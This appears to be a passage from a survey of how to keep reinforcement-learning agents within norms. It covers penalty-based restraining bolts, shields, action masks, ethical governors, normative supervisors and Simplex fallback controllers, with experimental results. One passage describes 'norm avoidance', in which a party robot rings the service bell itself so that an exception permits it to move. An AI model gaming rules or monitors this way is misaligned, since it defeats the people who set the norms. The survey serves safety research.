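One set of norms required the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, to give up its goods instead of fighting. The penalties were 5 points for entering and 120 for failing to hand over the goods. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area because of the map's layout, and it surrendered its goods there. It then avoided a second area, even though crossing it would have brought more resources. Avoiding the second area depended on resetting the automaton after the first violation, because otherwise the bolt would have penalised the merchant whichever way it went.

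Another bolt deducted 100 points for extracting wood but returned them if the merchant had no wood yet, and the merchant took wood exactly once. A third deducted 50 points for failing to reach the market by sunset, and the merchant chose a shorter, less profitable route.

Neufeld and colleagues found all these penalties by trial and error. This becomes awkward when norms conflict, because the right size for one penalty depends on the others. Changing a norm also meant retraining the agent.

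### Calculating the penalties

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the *ordered normative restraining bolt*, which calculates penalties from a ranking of the norms. It treats each norm as a separate objective. Alongside its estimate of future task reward, the agent keeps an estimate for each norm of how many violations lie ahead, with later ones counting for less. It chooses actions by combining the estimates:

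score of an action = expected task reward − r₁ × expected violations of norm 1 − r₂ × expected violations of norm 2 − …

The designers supply only the norms' order of importance. The ideal policy violates the highest norm as little as possible. Among policies that tie on that norm, it violates the next one as little as possible, and so on down the list, with the agent's own task last.

Finding the penalties that produce this policy takes two stages. The first uses *convex hull value iteration*, an algorithm that finds every policy that would be best under some choice of penalties. These policies form the convex hull, and the designers can identify the ideal policy among them from its expected violations. The second stage uses a linear program, a standard method for minimising or maximising a sum subject to a set of inequalities. It finds the penalties with the smallest total that make the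 ideal policy outscore every other policy in the hull by at least a small margin. For the merchant's small world, the corresponding inequality is the one that gave 103.14.

Neufeld and colleagues proved that a policy with the required priorities always exists, and that every policy optimal under the calculated penalties has those priorities. This result is stronger than Theorem 6, which would still hold if the rewards were so small that the agent ignored every rule. But it concerns a discounted count of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations twenty steps from now together count for about a quarter of one violation now. A policy that minimises this count could therefore postpone harm instead of reducing it.

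The ordered bolt also makes norms easier to change. Since the agent has a separate estimate for each norm, designers can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. They may need to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but they don't have to recompute the convex hull.

The first case study used the merchant again. Its most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its next was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one of those areas. With only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, ranked in that order, it crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived in time. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, presumably because the income from the market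 already gave the merchant a reason to go there.

The calculation gave a penalty of 2.9 for the norm about danger and 67.7 for the norm about surrendering goods, compared with the 5 and 120 found earlier by trial and error. In another case, the merchant was permitted to take wood only after 15 steps. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once it had permission, and then obeyed the ban again.

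The calculation takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies in the hull grows exponentially with the number of states, and every extra automaton multiplies the states. For the two conflicting norms, finding the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even though the game was simple and the map was small. Value iteration also normally requires the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so this method is less convenient than the original bolt, which needed no model of the world.

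### Pac-Man with neural networks

The merchant stores its estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action. A game such as Pac-Man has far too many states for such a table. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues therefore combined normative restraining bolts with two neural-network methods. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each action. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. In both cases, the network received the automaton states and 83 features of the game, such as the locations of the ghosts.

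Pac-Man moves through a maze eating 55 food pellets, worth 10 points each. Clearing the maze earns 500 points. Pac-Man loses one point for each step and 500 for being caught by either of the two ghosts. After eating one of two power pellets, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. A perfect game is worth 1,795 points, of which 800 come from eating ghosts.

The norms forbade earning some of these points. The "vegan" norm banned eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" version allowed eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The "hungry" norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. This conflicted with the vegan norm, and Neufeld and colleagues gave the hungry norm priority. The best Pac-Man could do under both norms was to eat one ghost early and no more. A final set of norms added a duty to pause for a turn after eating a ghost.

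For each set of norms and each method, the table gives averages from 20 trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games. For the agents without a bolt, the table includes all the ghosts they ate.

| Norms | Method | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games that missed the hungry deadline | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
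| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | – | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 12% | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and pause | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
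| Hungry, vegan and pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

Under the simple ban, the bolt reduced violations by more than 99%, and the agents won slightly more games than those without a bolt. The ban itself explains their much lower scores, since agents without a bolt ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, worth roughly 740 points. Under the vegetarian norm, the PPO agents avoided eating ghosts more than the norm required. They ate the permitted blue ghost far less often than the DQN agents did, probably because they had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

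When the norms conflicted, PPO found close to the best compromise, while DQN failed. DQN's agents missed the deadline for the more important norm in 41% of games and won only 18%. This may be partly because Neufeld and colleagues had chosen the penalties by testing them with PPO, but DQN had also done much worse in their preliminary runs with hand-picked penalties. Adding the duty to pause raised DQN's win rate to 77%. More rules should not make the game easier, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the particular penalties and on how training happens to go.

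They also trained DQN agents on images of the game. The agents learned the vegan norm, with about one violation per thousand games, but won only 65% of games on average under the hungry norm. They didn't learn to handle the conflicting norms. The penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, but the penalty for failing to eat one comes long after the missed opportunity, so it is hard for the agent to learn what it should have done.

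The bolts mostly gave fewer violations and higher scores than two rival methods that correct an agent's decisions by logical planning. Under the vegan norm, the rivals averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game. The bolts had the benefit of more training experience, but unlike the rival methods, they don't need an abstract model of the game.

### Searching for penalties

Calculating exact penalties would have been infeasible in Pac-Man, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for good ones. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, using an optimisation program that chose the next combination from earlier results. For each combination, they trained five policies, played 1,000 games with each policy and measured the score and the violations.

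Raising the penalty for breaking the vegan norm reduced both violations and score until both levelled off. The search selected a penalty of 1,637 points for eating a ghost, about eight times what the ghost is worth. With two conflicting norms, a high penalty for eating ghosts led the agent to miss the deadline more often.

This search uses far less memory than the exact method but still takes a lot of computing. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core. At that rate, a full search of 100 trials with five policies each takes around 2,500 core-hours. In a check on the merchant's world, the search found different penalties from the exact method, but the merchant learned the same behaviour.

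### Strict and relaxed priority

A search needs some way to decide which policy is best. Using a strict ranking of norms leads to the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. The car is following the ranking correctly, because even the smallest reduction in collisions outweighs every lower norm and the purpose of having a car. The merchant that circled its home had the same problem. Any agent that acts in an uncertain world is likely to face it, since doing nothing is often the surest way to avoid breaking the most important rule.

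Neufeld and colleagues relaxed the ranking by giving each policy a grade:

grade = average task reward ÷ highest possible reward + sum of b^rank × compliance

An agent's compliance with a norm is 1 if it never violates the norm and 0 if it violates the norm as often as possible. More important norms have a higher rank, and two norms can share a rank. The number *b* sets how much more each rank counts than the one below. With *b* = 10, the value in the main experiments, each rank counts ten times as much. As *b* grows, the grade approaches a strict ranking.

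Suppose the car has one norm, against collisions, with rank 1. Staying parked gives perfect compliance and no task reward, so its grade is *b*. A completed trip with a collision risk *p* has a grade of 1 + b(1 − p). The car should therefore drive if *p* is less than 1/b. With *b* = 10, it would drive even at a 9% risk of collision, which no one would accept. With *b* = 1,000,000, it would drive only if the risk were below one in a million. A relaxed ranking lets the car drive, but someone has to decide how much risk a trip is worth. A strict ranking sets that amount at zero, though its designers may not have realised they were choosing it.

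In Pac-Man, the relaxed ranking gave sensible results. With the hungry and vegetarian norms combined, raising *b* made the agent slightly better at meeting the deadline and considerably worse at sparing the orange ghost. Few people would want that trade-off, even if they thought the deadline mattered more.

Tulcan takes a different approach to the limits of fixed rankings. His value-based version of the bolt treats norms as expressions of human values, and it permits a violation when the values behind the norm justify it. This could help in situations that the people who wrote the norms didn't foresee, if the designers have described the values well enough for the agent to apply them.

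### What the technique lacks as a monitor

A bolt that works through rewards can't prevent violations during training, because the agent learns from a penalty only after it has broken the rule. Such violations are harmless in a simulation but not at a real party. Shielded methods restrict what the agent can do while it learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) presents a method that enforces temporal rules throughout training.

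After training, the bolt still can't block an action. If the robot reaches out to hand a child a glass of wine, the automaton only records the violation. The theorems offer little protection because they concern optimal policies, and a neural network only approximates one. The best Pac-Man agents under the vegan norm learned from images and still ate a forbidden ghost about once per thousand games. That rate is good for training by penalties, but it would be too high for violations as serious as giving a child wine.

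A policy can also be optimal and still break the rules. If the host later retrains the robot with a larger reward for each delivery, the old penalty for serving wine to children may be too small. Mistakes in the labels can also teach the robot to break the rules. If the bolt's face recognition regularly takes tall teenagers for adults, the robot receives no penalty for serving them and learns that it may do so. The robot may also learn to avoid situations in which a norm applies, which isn't always what the norm's author wanted.

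De Giacomo and colleagues suggest checking a trained policy before using it through model checking, which uses an algorithm to test whether every behaviour that a model allows satisfies a formula. This requires a model of how the robot's actions affect the bolt's labels, such as which movements put wine in front of which guests. The original technique was attractive because nobody had to build that model, but a host who wants proof that the robot will obey has to build it.

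## How does a monitor block or replace an action before it is taken?

A host with a model of how the robot's actions change the room can use it to check a finished policy and to build a monitor that vets each action before the robot takes it, both during and after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought this kind of monitor, called a shield, to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

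### Computing a shield

A monitor that only checks whether the next action breaks a rule can intervene too late. A car heading for a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but it has to brake long before that. A shield therefore has to find the states from which a violation is unavoidable and keep the system out of them.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the system and its environment. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and the system responds with an action. Anything the model allows is a legal move for the environment, however unlikely it is. The system wins if the play never reaches a state that breaks the rule. The states from which the system can be sure of winning form the *winning region*, and an algorithm can find them by elimination:

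1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
2. Delete each state in which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, with a pit in cell 5 that it must never enter. "Right" moves the robot one or two cells, and "left" moves it one cell, or leaves it in place if it is in cell 1. Cell 4 is icy, so a robot there slides into the pit whatever it does.

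| Cell | "Left" leads to | "Right" leads to | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | Left or right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 | Left |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Nothing, because the algorithm has deleted this cell |

The algorithm starts with cells 1 to 4. Being in cell 4 breaks no rule, but no action there is sure to stay within cells 1 to 4, so the first pass deletes it. In the second pass, each of the other three cells still has an action that is sure to stay within cells 1 to 3, so the algorithm stops. The shield then forbids "right" at cells 2 and 3 and allows it at cell 1. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would have allowed "right" at cell 2, since neither cell 3 nor cell 4 is the pit.

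If a rule depends on the past, each state of the game combines a state of the model with a state of the rule's automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. It loses up to one litre per second, and it gains between one and two litres per second while its valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill the tank from 94 litres. The algorithm derived this limit from the rules and the model.

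Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. If the environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts this as a win for the system, and the shield allows every action from then on. For instance, if the robot moved three cells to the right from cell 1, the shield would stop restricting it when it reached the ice.

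### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. At cell 2, the preemptive shield would offer only "left", while the post-posed shield would let the agent pick "right" and then send "left" to the motors.

The post-posed version is easier to add to an existing system because it works on an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the shield is used during training, designers have to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces an unsafe choice. They can penalise the unsafe choice, so that the agent learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out. Or they can give the unsafe choice the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent has no reason to avoid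 it. Either way, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

An agent can also submit a ranking of several actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the first safe action in the ranking, and the agent can update its estimates for the unsafe actions ranked above it in the same step.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A second grid, 15 by 9, also had another robot circling the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only agents without shields ever had negative rewards. On the larger grid, only one agent found the best path. It had a shield, ranked three actions at a time and was not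 penalised when the shield corrected its choices. Agents that were penalised settled on worse paths, so adding penalties to a shield can make an agent perform worse.

A simulated car learning to drive clockwise around a block learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the same car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but could not surface without any rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the agent's performance unchanged. In the water tank, agents with a shield reached the best policy much sooner than those without.

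Shields don't have to make an agent worse at its task, and they can keep it from wasting training on crashes. But these shields relied on unusually good information. The models of the two grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A robot at a real party would have neither an exact model of its surroundings nor direct access to their true state.

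### Allowing some risk

A shield that guarantees safety can make a task take much longer. Suppose the robot in the corridor starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 3, and "right" moves it one cell nine times out of ten and two cells otherwise. Without a shield, it can keep choosing "right", which takes about two moves per trip but lands it in the pit on 9% of trips. The shield blocks "right" in cell 2, so a robot that lands there has to go back to cell 1 and try again, and the average trip takes 19 moves.

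Often no course of action is completely safe. If children are running around at the party, a robot carrying a hot dish might collide with one of them anywhere outside the kitchen. The ordinary shield would then keep it in the kitchen. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that compares risks instead. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation after it, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield allows an action if:

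δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any available action

The designers choose δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.25, the shield allows actions with risks of up to 4%. The shield always allows at least one action.

A relative test has some odd results. With the same δ, it allows an action with an 80% risk if the safest alternative has a 20% risk. In the corridor, "left" at cell 2 has no risk, so the test forbids "right" for any δ above zero, even if moving right would take the robot onto the ice only once in a million moves.

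The calculation also assumes that the agent will be careful later, though the shield doesn't require it to be. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may make a violation highly likely. A stricter shield could put a fixed limit on each action's risk and assume the worst about all later choices. That would give a guarantee, but it might forbid every action or restrict the agent too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses the problem of providing such a guarantee.

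In their Pac-Man experiments, Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. A full model of the classic maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states because it has to record which food pellets remain. The pellets don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the researchers left them out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. This was still too many to analyse at once, so they calculated the shield separately for each state and each ghost and looked only ten steps ahead. Looking further ahead would also have been less informative, because errors in the learned model accumulate and a violation is often certain to happen eventually. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

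| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without and with shield | Games won without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

The shields raised scores in every maze, but the ghost still caught Pac-Man in 16% of games in the smallest maze, and Pac-Man never won in the largest. Looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man.

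In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. Using a shield at only the eight crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest, raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference, so designers can save a lot of computing by shielding only the places where accidents are likely.

Jansen and colleagues also let the shield lower δ when the agent stopped making progress and restore it once progress resumed. This is practical in a game but seems dangerous in a real system, where an agent may be stuck because every way forward is unsafe.

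### Rules about the past

The time needed to compute a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, and the agent then has to learn over a much larger set of states. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each action a formula about what has happened so far. The agent may take the action only when that formula is true. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, which includes De Giacomo, called such masks "preemptive restraining bolts".

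The formulas use temporal operators that look backwards. *Yesterday φ* is true if φ was true at the previous step. *φ since ψ* is true if ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after that. For the water tank, the formula for opening the valve is, in words:

the level is at most 93, and if the valve is closed now, it was also closed at the two previous steps

The mask can evaluate such a formula using only the current labels and the truth values of the formula's parts at the previous step, so the memory it uses depends on the formula's length and doesn't grow over time. At the party, the formula for handing a guest a drink could be "this guest has not received a drink at any earlier step".

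Varricchione and colleagues proved that masks can express the same constraints as shields and that an agent can still learn any policy that is optimal among those the mask allows. But a mask saves computation partly because its designer has to work out the dangers in advance. The shield's algorithm calculated the number 93, whereas the mask's designer has to put it in the formula. A designer who wrote only that the level must be below 100 would let the agent open the valve at 98 litres and flood the room. In the corridor, the designer would have to notice that the ice is as bad as the pit. The theorem also assumes that at least one action is always available, which the designer has to ensure. This is easy for the alcohol rule, because the robot can always keep hold of the glass.

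Masks are simplest when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so a mask can't check each one. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no existing method for masking continuous actions and proposed one that converts the agent's output into an action from a set already proven safe.

### Environments that nobody has modelled

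A designer who has no model can try to learn one from observations, but these can't establish that something never happens. If a robot has crossed a wet floor 1,000 times without slipping, the true slip rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the standard 95% confidence level. A shield built on such evidence can therefore offer a guarantee only with a certain confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach to unknown environments, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bases the shield on a learned model.

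To collect the observations, the robot would have to act before it had a reliable shield. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training the agent entirely on recorded experience. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shielding to that setting, though recordings provide little information about situations they don't include.

Designers may also know the form of the model but not all the numbers in it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses proofs that leave the unknown numbers as parameters. For example, a robot moving at speed *v* with braking rate *a* needs v²/(2a) to stop. An engineer can prove once that keeping at least this distance from guests is safe for any value of *a*. At one metre per second, a robot that can slow by one metre per second every second must stay half a metre away. If measurements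 later show that it can brake twice as hard, the shield can reduce the distance to a quarter of a metre without a new proof.

Even in a known environment, a shield can't enforce some rules by checking only the present state. A limit on a robot's acceleration, for instance, involves three successive positions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives an algorithm for rules about *k* successive states. It proves that for every *k* of two or more, in some cases remembering *k* states is enough to stay safe and remembering one fewer is not. A simple version of the algorithm takes time proportional to |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A better version considers only sequences that can actually occur, and takes time proportional to |S| × Bᵏ × |A|, where *B* is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. With 1,000 states, ten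 possible successors and *k* = 3, this reduces the work by a factor of about a million. The running time still grows exponentially with *k*.

### The ethical governor

Before shields were used in reinforcement learning, researchers in machine ethics were already building monitors that block actions. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype for military robots. The prototype restricts lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. Each constraint is expressed in propositional logic or in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

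If the governor intervenes, it warns the human operator of a possible ethical violation and notifies the robot's planning system, which can change the robot's tactics or the whole mission. At the party, a robot given the reason it couldn't serve the wine could go back for juice.

A robot can easily comply with a governor's limits on lethal force by holding its fire. It is harder to establish the facts, such as whether the people in view are civilians.

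### The consequence engine

Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction, and a monitor that only refuses dangerous actions can't enforce that part. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a monitor that uses an internal simulator of the robot and its surroundings to predict the results of the robot's possible actions, including what will happen to others nearby.

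This *consequence engine* runs alongside the robot's controller and suppresses actions whose simulated results are bad. According to an article on Robohub, a robotics website, the engine tests about 30 possible actions every half second, or roughly 17 milliseconds for each. The designers decide what counts as bad, which could be unsafe for the robot, harmful to a person or not allowed by a technical standard.

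In trials with small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one robot had a consequence engine and others stood in for people. The first robot sometimes put itself at risk to protect another from harm. Winfield (2014) described it on his blog as "minimally ethical" because it appeared to follow Asimov's first and third laws, but he did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

When two robots needed rescue at once, the results were worse. In one run that Winfield described, the rescuer dithered between them and saved neither. It was stuck between two ways of obeying the same law, unlike Asimov's Speedy, which was stuck between two laws of equal force. A likely reason for the dithering is that the engine evaluates the options afresh each time. If the two rescues look almost equally good, a small movement can reverse their order, and the robot turns round before reaching anyone. It would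 probably help to require the robot to finish a rescue it has started unless the other becomes much better.

A consequence engine is more flexible than a shield because it can simulate a situation when it arises, instead of working through every state in advance. But it can approve a harmful action if its simulation misses the harm. If it simulated "right" at cell 2 only once and the simulated robot moved one cell, it would approve the action, even though the same action could also put the robot on the ice. Even if the simulated robot landed on the ice, the engine would have to simulate another step to discover that the robot slides into the pit.

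### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced a monitor that reasons about laws and other norms while the agent runs. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the rules it can handle. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if this is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

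The *normative supervisor* writes these rules in defeasible deontic logic, in which, unlike in linear temporal logic, one rule can defeat another. At each step it goes through the following process:

1. It turns the current labels into facts, such as "the light is red".
2. It gives the facts and the norms to a theorem prover, which works out what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
3. It removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options.
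4. The agent takes whichever remaining action it has learned to value most.

If the road is clear, the permission to turn right overrides the ban on proceeding, so the car may turn. If another car is half a metre from its path, the permission doesn't apply and the ban still does.

If every action breaks some norm, a "lesser evil" component scores the actions by how much of the normative system they violate and offers only those that violate it least, so the agent can still act. A simple count of violations would favour one serious injury over two parking offences, unless the designers also accounted for each norm's importance.

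The supervisor needs labels for the current situation but no model of what the agent's actions will lead to, which makes it easy to install but limits its foresight. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that the agent can't include the norms in its planning and so can't learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible. In the corridor, a supervisor whose only norm was the ban on entering the pit would let the robot step onto the ice. Whoever writes the norms could fix this by adding that stepping onto ice counts as entering the pit, but would have to know about the slide in advance. The agent's behaviour is also no longer optimal, because the agent learned which actions to value without the restrictions.

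Running a theorem prover at every step is slow. Neufeld therefore proposed a "normative filter", a function computed in advance that replaces the prover and greatly shortens training. Another addition counts the violations each action involves, so an agent can learn to limit the damage after breaking a norm. In a 2023 thesis, Neufeld judged filtering actions and training with penalties to be "effective, albeit flawed", and best used together. Training can teach the agent to stay out of dilemmas, while the filter stops violations that the agent hasn't learned to avoid.

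People may also disagree about whether a norm applies in a given situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives a learning agent several advisers that represent different stakeholders and argue about this. Alcaraz also identifies *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms in a way that resembles reward hacking. Suppose the party robot has to keep still during speeches unless a guest rings for service. If it can reach the bell, it might learn to ring the bell itself. The supervisor would then find no violation, because the exception applies.

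### Comparing the designs

The table compares what these monitors need and how they behave when no available action complies.

| Monitor | Information needed besides labels | If no action complies | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Every outcome that each action could have | Has no safe action to offer | Mostly before use |
| Probabilistic shield | The probability of each outcome | Allows the least risky action | Mostly before use, up to hours |
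| Past-looking mask | None | Assumes this never happens | A little at each step |
| Ethical governor | None | Withholds lethal force and notifies the planner and operator | A check of the constraints before firing |
| Consequence engine | A simulator of the robot and those around it | May dither between bad options | About 30 simulations every half second |
| Normative supervisor | None | Allows the actions that violate least | A theorem prover at each step, or a filter computed in advance |

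Designs that need no model take less computation, but they can act ahead of a problem only if whoever wrote the rules anticipated it. Such a design is acceptable for serving alcohol, because the violation happens when the robot lets go of the glass. It is a poor choice for a robot carrying boiling soup through a crowd, because by the time the next step would cause a collision, the robot may be unable to stop.

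A monitor's effect on task performance depends on when it is added. An agent that trains with a shield or mask can learn the best policy available under the restrictions, and several of the shielded agents learned faster than unrestricted ones. An agent given a monitor only after training still prefers actions it can no longer take.

An ordinary shield never runs out of safe actions if the robot starts inside the winning region and the model is right. Either condition can fail in practice. Someone might switch the shield on when the robot is already on the ice, or a guest might push it there. The shield then can't recommend any action, even though some violations may be much worse than others. A designer can add a "lesser evil" rule, or have the monitor hand the robot over to a simpler controller designed only to limit the harm.

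## When should a monitor hand control to a simpler controller?

A fallback controller only has to keep the system safe, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. The monitor must hand over control before the point where even a perfect fallback controller couldn't prevent an accident. But if it switches too readily, the fallback controller will be in control most of the time, and it does the system's normal work badly.

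### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, set it out for industrial computing, and Lui Sha made the general case in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarises the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The design has three parts:

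- The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe.
- The decision logic, which is the monitor, chooses which of them commands the machine.

The idea also works for ordinary software. Suppose a fast sorting program sometimes makes mistakes. A checker can test whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and if not, give the job to a slow, verified program. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program. The checker can wait until the fast program has made a mistake, because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it. A car's monitor has to act before anything goes wrong, because the car can't undo its movements.

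Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety argument doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage for learned controllers. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it happens about once per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could show by test flights alone that a neural network is that reliable.

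### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. In Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, it is the largest set *R* that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback controller is in charge. If *s* is the current state, *a* is the action that the main controller proposes and *f(s, a)* is the state it leads to, the monitor switches when:

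f(s, a) is not in R

The monitor therefore checks the next state rather than the present one. If it let the system leave *R* and then switched, the fallback controller would take over in a state where nobody has shown that it works. If the system starts in *R*, it stays there, because each step follows either a proposal that keeps it in *R* or the fallback controller, which never leaves *R*.

Like a shield's winning region, the recoverable region leaves out states that break no rule yet but make a violation unavoidable. It can be smaller than the winning region, which includes every state from which *some* course of action is safe, because a fallback controller follows one fixed course of action. If the fallback controller can only brake, the monitor must take over even where a skilled driver could have steered round the obstacle. A simpler fallback controller is easier to verify, but it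 can shrink the space in which the main controller is free to act.

### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller does nothing but brake. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor decides to switch, and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

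The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls to 50 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so it has to switch at about 52 metres.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The car needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road doesn't hand over control until the gap is 50 metres. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect, leaving 40 metres for braking. It hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h, even though the monitor followed its rule and the fallback controller braked as hard as it could.

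| Speed | Distance needed on a dry road | Distance needed on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

Each distance is a point on the edge of the recoverable region, which depends on speed as well as position. Designers could build the monitor on the wet-road figures, but at 20 metres per second it would then take control 40 metres earlier than necessary on every dry day. The monitor could instead estimate the road's grip and adjust, but a wrong estimate could cause the same crash. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general form of the cautious approach, in which designers state a range for everything they are unsure of and the monitor requires safety across the whole range. This protects the car only if the range is wide enough to include ice.

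### Finding the edge of the region

For a car on a straight road, a short formula gives the edge of the safe region. Most machines are more complicated. In one of two approaches that Hobbs and colleagues describe for them, engineers work out a safe region in advance, so the monitor only has to look up whether the next state is inside it. The lookup is fast, but for complex machines, computing the region may be intractable or may give one much smaller than the true safe region.

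Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback controller while the machine runs. It starts the simulation from the state that the proposed action would produce and checks every point along the predicted path. Since it can't simulate forever, the path must end in a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. Longer predictions allow more states to count as recoverable, but they are more vulnerable to noise and errors in the model.

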